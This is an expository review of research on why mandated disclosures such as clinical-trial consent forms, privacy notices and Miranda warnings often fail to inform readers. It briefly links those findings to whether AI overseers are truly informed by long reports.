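# Evidence that mandated disclosure fails to inform decision-makers, and its bearing on AI oversight

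## What mandated disclosure is and how it is meant to inform

Mandated disclosure is regulation that requires one party to give another specified information before the other makes a decision. In the United States, lenders must state the cost of a loan, surgeons must describe the risks of an operation, and police officers must tell suspects about their rights to silence and to a lawyer before questioning them in custody (the Miranda warnings). Mandated disclosure does not regulate the prices, products or treatments themselves. It assumes that people decide better when they know more, and lawmakers have used it in many fields. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, both American law professors, searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois for *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010) and found several hundred such duties. The same assumption has carried over into AI oversight,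 where developers write long technical reports for the people who have to judge their models.

Mandated disclosure involves three parties. The rule-maker, which may be a legislature, an agency or a court, decides what information must be disclosed. The discloser holds that information and must supply it. The reader is the person the rule-maker wants to inform, whether or not that person reads the disclosure. For example, Congress (the rule-maker) passed the Truth in Lending Act in 1968, which requires a car buyer's lender (the discloser) to state the annual percentage rate, a uniform measure of what the credit costs. The buyer (the reader) can then compare one loan with another.

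Definitions of mandated disclosure differ. ASIC and AFM's *Disclosure* (2019), a joint report by the Australian and Dutch financial regulators, leaves out contract terms and advertising. Ben-Shahar and Schneider include contract terms because contract law expects sellers to make them available. They ask whether a standard package of information, chosen in advance by a rule-maker, helps people decide. They do not deny that information in general helps, though their readers sometimes forget this.

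### The steps from a rule to a better decision

For a disclosure to improve a decision directly, the discloser must supply the right information, and the reader must notice it, read it, understand it and use it. The resulting decision must also be better than the one the reader would have made without the disclosure.

The Clery Act, which followed the rape and murder of a student at Lehigh University, illustrates how many of these steps can fail at once. It requires roughly 6,600 American colleges to publish a yearly report on campus crime. As Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe it, the problems begin with collecting the data. Campus officers must count aggravated assaults by victim but robberies by incident, and one expert who audits colleges had never found a campus in full compliance. The reports give total crimes instead of rates, so readers must do the arithmetic themselves to compare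 a large college with a small one. Few get that far, and a campus official who visited dormitories on delivery day found bins full of the reports. A college that encourages students to report crimes also looks more dangerous than one that does not, which could mislead even a careful reader. Most of these details come from a single news article, so they show how a disclosure can fail but don't establish how often it does.

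Suppose a law aims to inform 1,000 people, and 80% of those who reach each step complete it. Now suppose that only 10% of the people who notice the document read it, while the rate at every other step stays at 80%.

| Step | People left if 80% pass every step | People left if only 10% read |
|---|---|---|
| Discloser supplies the information | 800 | 800 |
| Reader notices it | 640 | 640 |
| Reader reads it | 512 | 64 |
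| Reader understands it | 410 | 51 |
| Reader uses it | 328 | 41 |
| Decision improves | 262 | 33 |

If each of six steps in a row has an 80% success rate, disclosure helps about a quarter of people (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). The second version also limits what better drafting can do. Even if the text were so clear that every reader understood it, the number of people helped would rise only from 33 to 41.

Real losses are spread far less evenly than this. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite work by Yannis Bakos and colleagues, who found that about one in 1,000 online shoppers looked at the standard terms before agreeing to them, and that those who looked spent a median of 29 seconds. People can fail to understand a disclosure even when they don't have to read it. The psychologist Richard Rogers had detainees paraphrase parts of the Miranda warnings right after hearing them, and 38.5% showed good comprehension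 of the most simply worded versions.

The arithmetic is limited because it includes only benefits that come from individuals reading the disclosure themselves. A seller may also improve a product because the figures will become public, and an intermediary (a person, organisation or program that reads disclosures on others' behalf) may pass on a judgement to people who never see the document.

### Ben-Shahar and Schneider's thesis

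Ben-Shahar and Schneider published the final version of their article in the University of Pennsylvania Law Review in 2011 and turned it into a book in 2014. They argue that disclosure regularly fails because of what it demands of everyone involved. Ben-Shahar wrote more bluntly in his 2014 summary of the book, also titled *More Than You Wanted to Know*, that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good." Critics think this goes too far. Bubb, in *TMI?*, finds much of the diagnosis convincing but would test disclosures one by one, and The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* points to cases where disclosure seems to work.

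Ben-Shahar and Schneider's explanation begins with rule-makers. Disclosure laws appeal to them because the laws cost the treasury almost nothing, the discloser pays, and voters can see that someone has acted. The Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act by 92 votes to none. Pressure to legislate usually comes from what Ben-Shahar and Schneider call trouble stories, such as a family losing its house. Legislatures respond to these stories by requiring more disclosure, and there are no comparable stories that lead them to remove requirements. Asking readers what they want does little to shorten the list either. In one large survey, 76% of patients wanted to hear about every adverse effect of a treatment, however rare.

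Disclosers have their own reasons to over-include. American doctors must tell patients whatever a reasonable person would consider significant, and aspirin has more than two dozen known side effects, from heartburn to a rupture of the stomach wall. Reciting them all avoids the legal risk of leaving one out, although the patient may have stopped listening. Other disclosers would prefer the reader not to understand. When health plans had to reveal how they paid their doctors, almost none mentioned that the payments might worsen the doctors' behaviour.

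Readers lack time and skill. In one study, women of above-average literacy answered three questions about simple probabilities, such as how often a coin comes up heads in 1,000 tosses. Thirty percent got none right and 16% got all three. Many people also do not want to make their own decisions. Patients in another study averaged 80 on a scale from 0 to 100 for wanting information, but 33 for wanting to make their own medical decisions. Ben-Shahar and Schneider emphasize this gap because patients who would rather leave the choice to a doctor have little reason to study the form.

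The two authors also distinguish overload from accumulation, which matters for any proposed remedy. Overload occurs when one disclosure holds more than the reader can process, so that understanding or decision quality suffers. Miranda warnings, for example, average 96 words, but according to Rogers a suspect can take in fewer than 75. Accumulation occurs when many disclosures compete for a reader's time, though each might be readable alone. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, the authors' restatement of their case in The Regulatory Review, gives a mortgage example. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, designed a loan form that did well in laboratory tests. But at the closing, the borrower receives it as one of at least 50 forms, which can run to more than a hundred pages, and no agency has the power to reduce the full set.

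Simplification, which makes the same disclosure shorter, plainer or better laid out, can therefore cure overload without solving accumulation. In the accumulation argument, attention is like a common pasture on which every rule-maker grazes a few more animals. The reasoning is hard to fault, because a day has only so many hours. The best-known illustration is an invented consumer named Chris, who reads everything the law puts in front of him, from the sticker on his toaster to an airline's terms, and falls asleep over his refinancing papers. The example makes accumulation easy to picture, but it doesn't help anyone estimate how much attention the fifty-first form takes away from the other fifty.

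### Three claims about more information

People who say that disclosure fails may mean any of the following:

- More information produces no more understanding.
- More information produces less understanding.
- More information produces worse decisions.

Each claim needs its own evidence. To show that extra information adds no understanding, a researcher must compare people who received it with people who did not, and find similar test scores. To show that it reduces understanding, the researcher must find lower scores among those who received it. Neither result shows that people made worse decisions, because a person can score badly on a test and still choose well, perhaps by following a competent doctor's advice. Showing that decisions were worse requires some standard of what a good decision would have been.

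Much of the evidence that Ben-Shahar and Schneider collect shows only that readers still know little after a disclosure, which is a weaker claim than all three. For example, Mark Hall and colleagues tried to teach members of health plans how the plans paid doctors. They mailed the information, then quizzed the members by telephone and repeated whatever the members had missed. Knowledge rose greatly, but a majority still could not answer more than half of the questions. Ben-Shahar and Schneider count this as a disappointment, and it is one for anyone who hoped for well-informed patients, but the added information clearly did increase understanding.

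The evidence on decisions is also mixed. The psychologist Paul Slovic asked expert horse-race handicappers to predict races from 5, 10, 20 or 40 pieces of data. With more than five, their accuracy did not improve, but their confidence rose and their predictions became less consistent. The experiment does not show that the extra data led them to pick worse horses. ASIC and AFM provide stronger evidence of harm, listing some disclosures that increased people's trust in advisers with conflicts of interest and others that reduced credit card repayments. The evidence on consent forms, privacy notices, loans, prospectuses and AI reports has to be judged case by case against all three claims, because a finding that settles one often leaves the other two unresolved.

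### How researchers measure success

The most common measure is a comprehension test, which checks whether readers can correctly answer questions about the disclosed matter, rather than how informed they feel. The two can differ greatly. Rogers questioned college students who said they knew their Miranda rights, and 95.6% of them wrongly believed that any confession would cancel their right to a lawyer.

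In a typical experiment, one group sees the disclosure, a control group does not, and both answer the same questions. This isolates the effect of the document well, but because the researcher hands it to participants, the experiment does not test whether people would notice or read it on their own. Craswell (2013), in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures*, describes a partial remedy in which researchers give participants a magazine article with an advertisement inside the cover and do not mention the advertisement until afterwards, so that people can ignore it as they would at home.

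Other researchers study people's choices, which are closer to what the rule-maker cares about. But records of actual purchases are hard to get, so many studies ask people what they would buy instead. Choices are also hard to interpret by themselves. A patient who goes ahead with an operation after receiving the form may have weighed the risks or skipped the page, and one who refuses may have understood the risks or greatly overestimated them.

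Market outcomes, such as prices, sales and product quality, can reveal benefits of disclosure that don't depend on an individual reader understanding it. Craswell separates static disclosures, which help people choose among the products already on sale, from dynamic ones, which give sellers a reason to improve the products. He writes *s* for a product's true safety and *r* for the safety that buyers believe it has. A static disclosure succeeds if it brings *r* closer to *s*. A seller considering a safer design cares how much buyers' beliefs will change if the product does, which Craswell writes as ∂r/∂s. The ideal value is 1, where buyers give the seller exactly as much credit as the improvement deserves. If the value is below 1, sellers gain too little from making products safer, so they provide too little safety.

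The aims of informing shoppers and giving companies a reason to improve their products can conflict. If every food package carried the same warning about salt, shoppers might better understand the general danger of salt but pay less attention to differences between brands. They would then score better on a comprehension test, but companies would have a weaker incentive to sell food with less salt.

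Market data have their own weakness, since many things change at once. After American law made nutrition labels compulsory, sales of the fattiest salad dressings fell. Ben-Shahar and Schneider reply that tastes may already have been moving that way. Sales figures alone cannot show whether the labels caused the drop or whether buyers understood them. Whether disclosure is judged to work often depends on the measure chosen. Craswell mostly agrees with Ben-Shahar and Schneider, but his main complaint is that they never say what would count as success.

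### Overseers and the full-information standard

An overseer is a person or body with authority to approve, correct or stop an AI system. Overseers who work from a developer's report, or from an AI's own account of what it did, are readers of a disclosure, whether or not the law required it. Under one proposed test, the full-information standard, an AI's influence on an overseer is legitimate if the overseer would accept it, or decide the same way, with all the relevant facts. The informed verdict is the decision the overseer would reach if they understood all those facts. Applying the standard requires finding out what that verdict would be, and the obvious method is to give a real overseer the facts and ask. Evidence about mandated disclosure is relevant to whether this method works. If fuller documents often leave readers understanding no more, or less, then an overseer who has received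 everything may still give an answer that differs from the informed verdict, and a signature at the end of a long report is weak evidence that the two agree. Overseers may well do better than borrowers or patients, since many have training and some read such material as their job. However, professional status alone does not guarantee this. Among the specialists who choose health plans for American employers, only about a fifth used any system for weighing one feature against another, and 12% decided on a single dimension such as cost.

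## Consent forms in clinical trials

Consent to medical research is a useful test of mandated disclosure because researchers have run randomised experiments on consent forms since at least 1969. Before someone joins a clinical trial, staff must explain the study's purpose, procedures, risks and alternatives. They do this in a written form and usually in conversation too. An ethics committee (in the US, an institutional review board) approves the form beforehand. The trial's sponsor, often a drug company, is the discloser, and the person deciding whether to join is the reader.

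Consent forms for clinical trials are long. In *Informed Consent*, a slide presentation on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) website, Kass, of Johns Hopkins University's bioethics institute, puts the median form for a lung cancer trial at 21 pages and the average form for a Covid trial at 8,333 words. Kass adds that forms get longer and more complex as the study gets riskier.

### What participants understand in ordinary practice

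The best estimate of how much participants understand in ordinary practice comes from Tam, Huy and colleagues (2015), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades*. They pooled 103 studies that questioned patients, or the parents of child patients, about real trials. They excluded studies that tested ways of improving consent or used only healthy volunteers.

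About three quarters of participants understood that they could leave at any time (75.8%) and that they were taking part in research (74.7%). Fewer understood the purpose of the study (69.6%) or its risks and side effects (67.0%). Only about half understood what a placebo was (53.3%) or what randomisation was (52.1%), the use of chance to decide who gets which treatment. Tam and colleagues found no improvement in understanding over 30 years.

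These figures depend partly on how and when researchers asked. Although 67.0% counted as understanding the risks, only 54.9% could name one. Forgetting also explains some of the shortfall, since the largest group in the analysis, 1,789 Americans in a cholesterol study, were interviewed about five years after the trial.

Results vary so widely between studies that the averages are a poor guide to any single trial. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021), in *The reality of informed consent*, reviewed 14 studies and found that understanding of randomisation ranged from 10% among rheumatology patients in Argentina to 96% in one group of Americans considering an HIV vaccine trial. In another of the 14, participants could look up the answers in the consent form, but correct answers about the study's benefits still ranged from about 35% to 97%, depending on whether people found the relevant passage.

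PLOS One's editors retracted a more recent estimate in June 2025. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials*, had reported on 117 studies and put understanding of randomisation at 39.4% and of placebos at only 4.8%. The fall in understanding of placebos from 53.3% to 4.8% would have been hard to believe anyway, because the review covered only 14 more studies than the earlier one. In their notice, *Retraction* (2025), the editors cited possible manipulation of the publication process and said this put the validity of the results in doubt. The figures therefore can't count as evidence that understanding has risen or fallen since 2015.

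These baseline figures do not show how much the form contributed or whether a different form would have done better. Researchers have to vary the form to find out.

### A form one third as long

The largest experiment of this kind took place inside START, an international trial of whether people with HIV should begin antiretroviral drugs immediately or wait. Grady, Touloumi and colleagues (2017), in *A randomized trial comparing concise and standard consent forms*, randomly assigned 154 hospitals and clinics in 21 countries to use one of two forms. The standard form had 5,927 words and the concise form had 1,821. At an average adult reading speed of 238 words a minute, the standard form takes about 25 minutes to read and the concise form about 8. Grady and colleagues assigned whole sites rather than individual patients so that staff would not use both forms and mix up the explanations.

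Right after signing the consent form, 4,229 patients completed a survey. The main question was how researchers would decide who started treatment early, and the correct answer was a random method like flipping a coin. Of the patients given the standard form, 82.0% answered correctly, compared with 80.2% of those given the concise form. The median score across all 16 comprehension questions was 13 in both groups.

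Grady and colleagues designed the study as a non-inferiority trial, to show that the concise form was not appreciably worse than the standard one. An ordinary comparison that finds no significant difference cannot establish this, because a small study will often miss a difference that exists. The researchers therefore decided in advance how large a loss they would tolerate, which was 7.5 percentage points. The concise form passes if the entire 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of values compatible with the data) for its percentage of correct answers minus the standard form's lies above −7.5 points.

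After adjustment for differences between sites, *d* was +0.75, with an interval from −3.8 to +5.2, so the concise form passed easily. The unadjusted percentages slightly favor the longer form, but they don't account for these differences, and sites enrolled from 1 to 326 patients each. The concise form could have lowered understanding by almost 4 points or raised it by 5. Even so, the longer form's roughly 4,100 additional words produced no detectable increase in understanding.

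It is less clear that the form made no difference by itself, because staff also talked to the patients before they signed. At 74 of the 154 sites, staff typically spent an hour or more explaining the trial. If one form alone would leave 60% of patients understanding randomisation and another 70%, but staff keep explaining until about 80% understand, a survey after signing will show no difference between the forms. Grady and colleagues argue that randomising so many sites isolated the effect of the form. Randomisation makes the conversations similar on average in the two groups, but it cannot remove their effect on what patients know when they answer the survey.

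The concise form in START was much shorter than the standard form but only slightly easier to read. The standard form scored 10.3 and the concise form 9.2 on the Flesch-Kincaid scale, which uses sentence and word length to estimate the American school grade a reader needs. Simplification was hard because sponsors and ethics committees worried about giving patients less information.

Other factors were more strongly associated with understanding than the form was. Among patients who had not finished high school, 73.4% answered the randomisation question correctly, compared with 93.3% of those with postgraduate education. At sites that always mailed the form before the visit, 86.0% of patients answered correctly, compared with 77.9% elsewhere. Sites were not randomly assigned to mail the form, so those that did may have been better organised. A randomised trial of mailing would be worthwhile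 because mailing costs little.

Smaller experiments have mostly given similar results. In *Comprehension and Informed Consent*, Stunkel, Benson and colleagues (2010) gave 138 volunteers in an early-stage drug study either Pfizer's standard consent form or a shorter, easier one, and average comprehension was about the same. In another experiment, described in Relias Media's *Research Offers Clues on How to Improve Informed Consent*, asthma patients first chose the information that mattered most to their decision. A second group of patients understood as much from a short form based on those choices as from the full form, and found the short form more engaging.

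### Three forms for one stroke trial

Testing a consent form without staff present shows more clearly what the form itself does. In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, Emanuel, Lopez-Rico and colleagues (2026) asked 334 American adults to imagine they were patients considering a study of a stroke-prevention drug. Each person read one of three forms online.

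The long form came from a real study that the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb ran in 30 countries. To make the medium form, the team cut repetition, shortened sentences, put the risks into tables and added timelines of clinic visits. A health literacy company then replaced difficult words, changing "reimbursed" to "getting paid back", for example. For the short form, the team adapted a two-page summary template that the FDA published in draft in 2024.

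Each page had a timer to encourage full reading, and participants could not go back. They then answered 14 comprehension questions without the form in front of them.

| | Long form | Medium form | Short form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 103 | 107 | 124 |
| Words | 7,080 | 3,941 | 1,376 |
| Pages | 21 | 14 | 3 |
| Reading grade | 10.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Average comprehension score | 65.7% | 79.3% | 69.3% |
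| Named the drug's most common risk | 31.1% | 68.2% | 57.3% |
| Understood randomisation | 57.3% | 73.8% | 71.0% |
| Found the form too long | 39.8% | 12.1% | 16.1% |
| Felt well or very well informed | 93.2% | 96.2% | 95.9% |

Readers of the medium form averaged 11.1 correct answers out of 14, compared with 9.2 for the long form and 9.7 for the short form. The medium form's lead over each of the others was statistically significant, but the difference between the long and short forms was not. Neither the long nor the short form produced significantly better scores than the medium form on any question.

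The gap of almost 14 points between the long and medium forms is some of the best evidence that a disclosure in its usual form can leave people understanding less than they could. The experiment does not show that overload caused the gap, because the forms differed in more than length. The medium form was 44% shorter, but it was also almost five school grades easier to read and had tables and timelines that the original lacked. A fourth form, as long as the original but in the medium form's plain language, would have helped to separate these causes. Emanuel and colleagues put more weight on the plain language and graphics than on the word count.

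The medium and short forms are easier to compare because they had similar reading levels and both used tables and timelines. They differed mainly in how much information they contained. The short form's readers scored 10 points lower, which suggests that a form can also contain too little. More of them wanted further information about the study's procedures (14.5%, against 9.3% for the medium form and 2.9% for the long one). But part of the gap in scores could come from the test, because its questions may have covered details that the short form mentioned only briefly, whether or not those details would have mattered to a patient's decision.

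Since 2018, federal research rules have required the consent forms they cover to begin with key information, and the FDA's template would add a summary to the full form. Emanuel and colleagues' short form was this summary alone, rewritten from an eighth-grade to below a sixth-grade reading level, so their trial does not show that the FDA's proposal would fail. However, they cite evidence that people who receive a summary with a full form routinely ignore the full form, so the summary may be all that many participants read.

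People may skip or skim even a very short form. In an interview for IRB Advisor's *Is ‘Informed Consent’ an Oxymoron?*, the researcher Perrault recalls testing forms of 150 to 190 words. About 21% of participants did not read them at all, and about 69% skimmed them.

The stroke experiment has important limits. The participants were not patients considering the trial and had nothing at stake. They also knew the researchers would test their comprehension, which probably made them read more carefully than usual. The test was closed-book, so it measured memory as well as understanding, whereas real patients can take the form home and check it. The researchers had written the medium form themselves and expected it to do best, and they did not pre-register the study by publicly recording their plan before collecting the data. Emanuel and colleagues report that the medium form neither raised nor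 lowered comprehension among less-educated and minority participants. The researchers had deliberately recruited extra people from these groups, for whom simplification should matter most.

### Why the trials disagree

An older review suggests that much of the disagreement comes from whether forms are tested in simulated or real studies. Nishimura, Carey and colleagues (2013), in *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process*, reviewed randomised trials of 54 ways to improve consent, including 22 revised forms. Eight of the 15 forms tested in simulated studies, where participants only imagined enrolling, produced a significant gain, compared with one of the seven tested in real studies. Along with its revised wording, that one form required people to opt out of the study instead of opting in.

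START and the stroke experiment fit this pattern. A careful reader in a simulation can learn only from the form, so a better form raises the score. In a real trial, staff may explain what a poor form does not, and some patients may not read either version closely. The researchers' outlook is unlikely to explain the difference, because Ezekiel Emanuel co-wrote the START study, the Pfizer study and the 2026 experiment. Not every real study fits the pattern, however. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Short and Standard-Length Consent Forms* describes a real genetic study in which a short form compared favourably with the standard one on almost every measure, including recall.

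Nishimura and colleagues pooled some of the results, but the experiments differed so much in their tests and participants that the pooled figure is a poor guide to what a typical rewrite would achieve. They report that better forms raised understanding by 1.73 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would place the average reader of a revised form above about 96% of the people who read the old one. Yet among the 21 revised forms for which they list scores, the median gain was only 3 percentage points. A few simulated studies had far larger gains, such as a rise from 64% to 85% for a colour booklet.

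The literature does not show that less information is always better. *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* summarises a 1998 review of 14 studies, in which people who received more information were generally more aware that they were in research, that participation was voluntary, that they could withdraw and that other treatments existed. There seemed to be a best amount of detail about side effects, beyond which more became a burden. People who received more information and more time to think also tended to consent less often, but refusing a trial can also be a mistake. In the stroke experiment, willingness to join did not differ significantly between the forms.

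### Feeling informed and being informed

In every group of the stroke experiment, more than 93% of participants felt well informed or very well informed. Readers of the long form got about a third of the questions wrong, and fewer than a third of these readers could name the drug's most common risk. Yet they felt almost exactly as well informed as readers of the medium form. Asking participants how informed they felt would not have shown which form worked best.

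Real patients show the same gap between how informed they feel and how much they know. In START, 98.9% of patients in both groups were satisfied with how they had learned about the trial, although about one in five did not know that chance would decide their treatment. In the Argentine study that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed, 51.4% of 105 rheumatology patients rated their own knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3% scored high when tested. Most of the 105 (83.5%) recalled reading the whole form.

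People can judge their own understanding to some extent. In *Understanding Informed Consent*, Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026) gave 275 Romanian adults a description of a minor diagnostic procedure, then asked them eight questions. Participants averaged 6.81 correct answers. Those who felt better informed tended to know more, but with many exceptions. The correlation between how well they thought they understood and how well they scored was 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. Their scores had no significant relationship with their willingness to sign a consent form.

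The Romanian participants volunteered through social media and were mostly educated and urban, so their high scores may not generalize to hospital patients. The 23 who worked in health care scored slightly lower than everyone else. That group is too small to support much of a conclusion, but its scores give no reason to assume that professionals' understanding needs less checking.

A likely reason for the gap is that readers can't easily tell what they missed. A patient who skips the sentence about randomisation may assume that a doctor will choose the treatment, without feeling uninformed. A signature or a satisfaction survey will not reveal this mistake, so someone has to ask the patient how the treatment will be chosen.

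### Conversation, quizzes and explaining back

In several of the trials that Nishimura and colleagues reviewed, staff talked to participants for longer or checked what they knew. The percentages below are average comprehension scores.

| What researchers added or changed | Participants | Usual process | With the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone call from a cancer nurse | 230 cancer patients | 66% | 83% |
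| Extra conversation with the enrolling doctor | 113 patients with HIV | 60% | 63% (not significant) |
| Uniform procedure in which doctors disclosed everything | 57 cancer patients | 62% | 74% |
| Leaflet and a standard discussion with staff, UK | 21 parents | 69% | 85% |
| Leaflet and a standard discussion with staff, US | 20 parents | 66% | 75% (not significant) |
| Group discussion with a nurse instead of individual counselling | 118 parents in India | 73% | 73% (not significant) |
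| Repeating a quiz, up to three times, after any wrong answer | 100 elderly volunteers | 69% | 89% |

Conversation helped in some trials and made little difference in others. The nurse's telephone call raised scores by 17 points and the doctor's extra conversation by only 3, but these trials used different patients and tests, so we can't conclude from them that nurses explain better than doctors. When Nishimura and colleagues pooled the trials of longer discussion, the average gain was 0.53 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.21 to 0.84), which would move an average participant to about the 70th percentile of the comparison group. Several of these trials, including the one with the nurse, took place in real studies, unlike most of the tests of revised forms.

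In the trial in which doctors disclosed everything, fuller disclosure raised understanding by 12 points, which counts against the view that patients simply receive too much information. But the doctors gave the information in person, so the result may not apply to a longer document. The leaflet trials combined a written summary with discussion, and their samples were so small that the 9-point gain in the American trial could have been due to chance.

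Giving people the same quiz questions until they answer correctly will raise their scores on those questions, even if they learn nothing else. The gain from 69% to 89% may therefore overstate how much the volunteers learned about the study as a whole.

In explain-back, which clinicians usually call teach-back, a staff member describes the study or operation and then asks the patient to repeat the main points in their own words. The staff member explains again anything the patient missed or got wrong, and can ask once more. Kass suggests asking people what will happen if they join the study, and presenting the question as a check on how well the staff explained it. This takes no preparation, and Kass considers open questions even better than a quiz. An open question is more likely to reveal a misunderstanding because giving a correct account unprompted is harder than choosing the right option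 from a list.

The best summary of the evidence concerns consent to treatment rather than to research. *Interventions to Improve Patient Comprehension in Informed Consent* (Glaser, Nouri and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 52 studies of medical and surgical procedures. Written aids significantly improved comprehension in 6 of 14 cases, videos, models and other audiovisual aids in 15 of 27, and interactive programs on computers, tablets or phones in 11 of 13. All three interventions that combined discussion with a check of patients' understanding improved comprehension. Two of them asked patients to explain key points back to the doctor. In the third, patients took a knowledge test and received a corrected copy, and a nurse then phoned them and adapted the explanation to what they had misunderstood.

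Three successes in three studies are encouraging but limited evidence. Glaser and colleagues judged one of the three to have a high risk of bias, along with 22 of the other 49 studies in the review. They also counted statistically significant results without estimating the average gain, so a small improvement in a large trial could count as a success while a larger one in a small trial did not.

Their figures for written aids complicate the case for simplification. Comprehension improved in 6 of 10 cases when researchers gave patients written material in addition to the standard process, but in none of the 4 cases when they replaced part of that process with new written material. With so few studies, the difference could easily be chance, but the results at least count against a general rule that each extra page leaves people knowing less.

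Kass complains that researchers have known for decades that shorter forms and more discussion improve understanding, yet forms have kept getting longer. START and the Pfizer study suggest that the claim about shorter forms is overstated. The evidence for discussion is somewhat better, but discussion takes staff time and is hard to regulate. As Emanuel and colleagues point out, an ethics committee can read and revise a consent form before a trial begins, but it cannot review the conversations that follow. A legal duty to supply a document is much easier to enforce than a duty to check whether the patient understood it.

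## Privacy notices

A privacy notice sets out what personal data a company collects and what it does with them. Website visitors get only a link to the notice, whereas patients considering a clinical trial usually have someone to explain the consent form. Some US laws require privacy notices, including one covering banks and another covering children's websites. Where no law required them, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, encouraged companies to publish notices and then held them to what they had published. The FTC hoped that people would compare companies' practices and that companies would compete to offer better ones, which could happen only if enough people read the notices.

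### Whether anyone reads

The best data on how often people read disclosures come from the study of online shoppers that Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite, though it covered software licences rather than privacy notices. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 retail shoppers opened the licence agreement.

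*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009), an earlier version of the study with a somewhat smaller sample, used a record of every page that a panel of American households visited in January 2007. It left out companies that made buyers click "I agree" at the checkout, so that opening the licence was always optional. Many visitors to a software company's website only want a manual or a user forum, so the study tried stricter and looser definitions of a shopping visit.

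| Shopping visit to a software retailer | Visits | Visitor opened the licence |
|---|---|---|
| At least two pages viewed | 120,545 | 55 (0.05%) |
| At least five pages viewed | 67,769 | 50 (0.07%) |
| Checkout begun | 5,509 | 5 (0.09%) |

The highest figure was 0.17%, which came from combining all of a person's visits to a company in a month and counting only people who began a checkout. Even this overstates how many people read the licence, because a visit to the licence page counted if it lasted one second. The average licence had 2,277 words, which would take eight or ten minutes to read, but the typical visitor to the page left in under half a minute.

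Some economists argue that low readership does little harm. If a seller cannot tell which buyers read the terms, it has to offer everyone terms that satisfy the readers, so a small informed minority can protect the rest. Bakos and colleagues estimated how large that minority would have to be. Suppose 1,000 people want a program that costs $100, and fairer terms, such as a year of technical support, would cost the seller $20 per copy, or $20,000 for all 1,000. With harsh terms, the seller loses only the sales to people who read them and walk away, which is $200 if there are two such people. The seller therefore does better with fair terms only if more than 200 of the 1,000 are readers. The $20 is a rough guess based on what companies charged for support, but the actual number of readers was about 200 times too small, so even a large error in the guess would not change the conclusion. Bakos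 and colleagues acknowledge that concern for reputation might still restrain sellers.

The figure of one reader in 1,000 may not apply to privacy notices. The Behavioural Insights Team puts the share of people who open terms and privacy policies at anywhere from under 1% to about 20%, in a technical report on six online experiments that accompanied *Improving consumer comprehension* (2019), its review for the British government. The best-known anecdote is again about a licence, in which the company PC Pitstop hid an offer of a possible reward. *The No-Reading Problem in Consumer Contract Law* (2014) reports that four months passed before anyone claimed the $1,000.

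### The time it would take to read everything

Skipping privacy notices may be reasonable, given how many there are. McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, calculated how long it would take an American internet user to read, once a year, the policy of every website they visited. Their calculation is the standard example of how disclosures accumulate.

McDonald and Cranor multiplied the time it takes to read one policy by the number of websites a person visits in a year. They measured the policies of 75 popular websites and found a median length of 2,514 words. At 250 words a minute, a typical speed for someone with a high school education, one policy takes about 10 minutes to read.

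The number of websites was harder to establish, because the audience-measurement company Nielsen had only weekly and monthly counts. After dividing up the sites that people visited in both places, McDonald and Cranor attributed 59 sites a month to work and 112 to home. Multiplying by 12 would count many sites repeatedly, since people return to them. At work, for example, people visited 25 different sites a week but only 66 a month, which is 66% of the 100 they would have visited if every week's sites had been new. The equivalent figure at home was 74%. McDonald and Cranor applied the same discounts to the step from months to a year:

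- At work: 59 × 12 × 0.66 ≈ 467 sites
- At home: 112 × 12 × 0.74 ≈ 995 sites
- In total: 1,462 sites × 10 minutes ≈ 244 hours

McDonald and Cranor estimated that reading privacy policies would take a person 244 hours a year, with a range of 181 to 304 hours depending on the length of the policies and the number of sites. The central estimate is equivalent to 40 minutes a day, at a time when Americans spent an estimated 72 minutes a day online. People often misquote the figure. McDonald and Cranor's own conclusion gives 201 hours, and Ben-Shahar (2017), in his testimony to Congress, *The Failure of Transparency*, put it at 76 days of full-time reading. At eight hours a day, 244 hours is about 30 days.

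The discount for repeat visits is the least certain step, because a pattern across four weeks may not hold across 12 months. McDonald and Cranor checked it against a study of 25 people who visited an average of 390 different sites over about 105 days. At a constant rate, that would be about 1,360 sites a year, which is close to their estimate, although the 25 were acquaintances of the researchers. The calculation also assumes that obscure websites have policies as long as those of the 75 popular ones. If their policies are much shorter, or if many sites share one, the total is too high.

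Few people would read every word, so McDonald and Cranor also timed 212 volunteers as they looked for a company's street address, which was always near the end of its policy. This took about 6.3 minutes, or 154 hours a year for all 1,462 sites. Their more famous estimate is that reading every policy would cost the US $781 billion a year, compared with about $21 billion spent on all online advertising in 2007. That number depends heavily on how one values time. McDonald and Cranor valued an hour at work at twice the average wage and an hour at home at a quarter of it, so reading at work makes up about a third of the time but almost four fifths of the cost.

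The web has changed since 2008, and Cranor has not updated the figure. The journalist Geoffrey Fowler found that the privacy policies for the apps on his phone added up to nearly a million words, according to an article from Carnegie Mellon University, where Cranor teaches. Reading those policies alone would take about 67 hours at 250 words a minute.

Each policy takes only ten minutes to read, so overload explains little of this burden. Shortening one policy would barely reduce the total, but if every site used a 250-word notice, yearly reading time would fall from 244 hours to about 24. That is still a lot of time for one kind of disclosure, and spending it would be worthwhile only if people understood and used the short notices.

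### Best-practice notices

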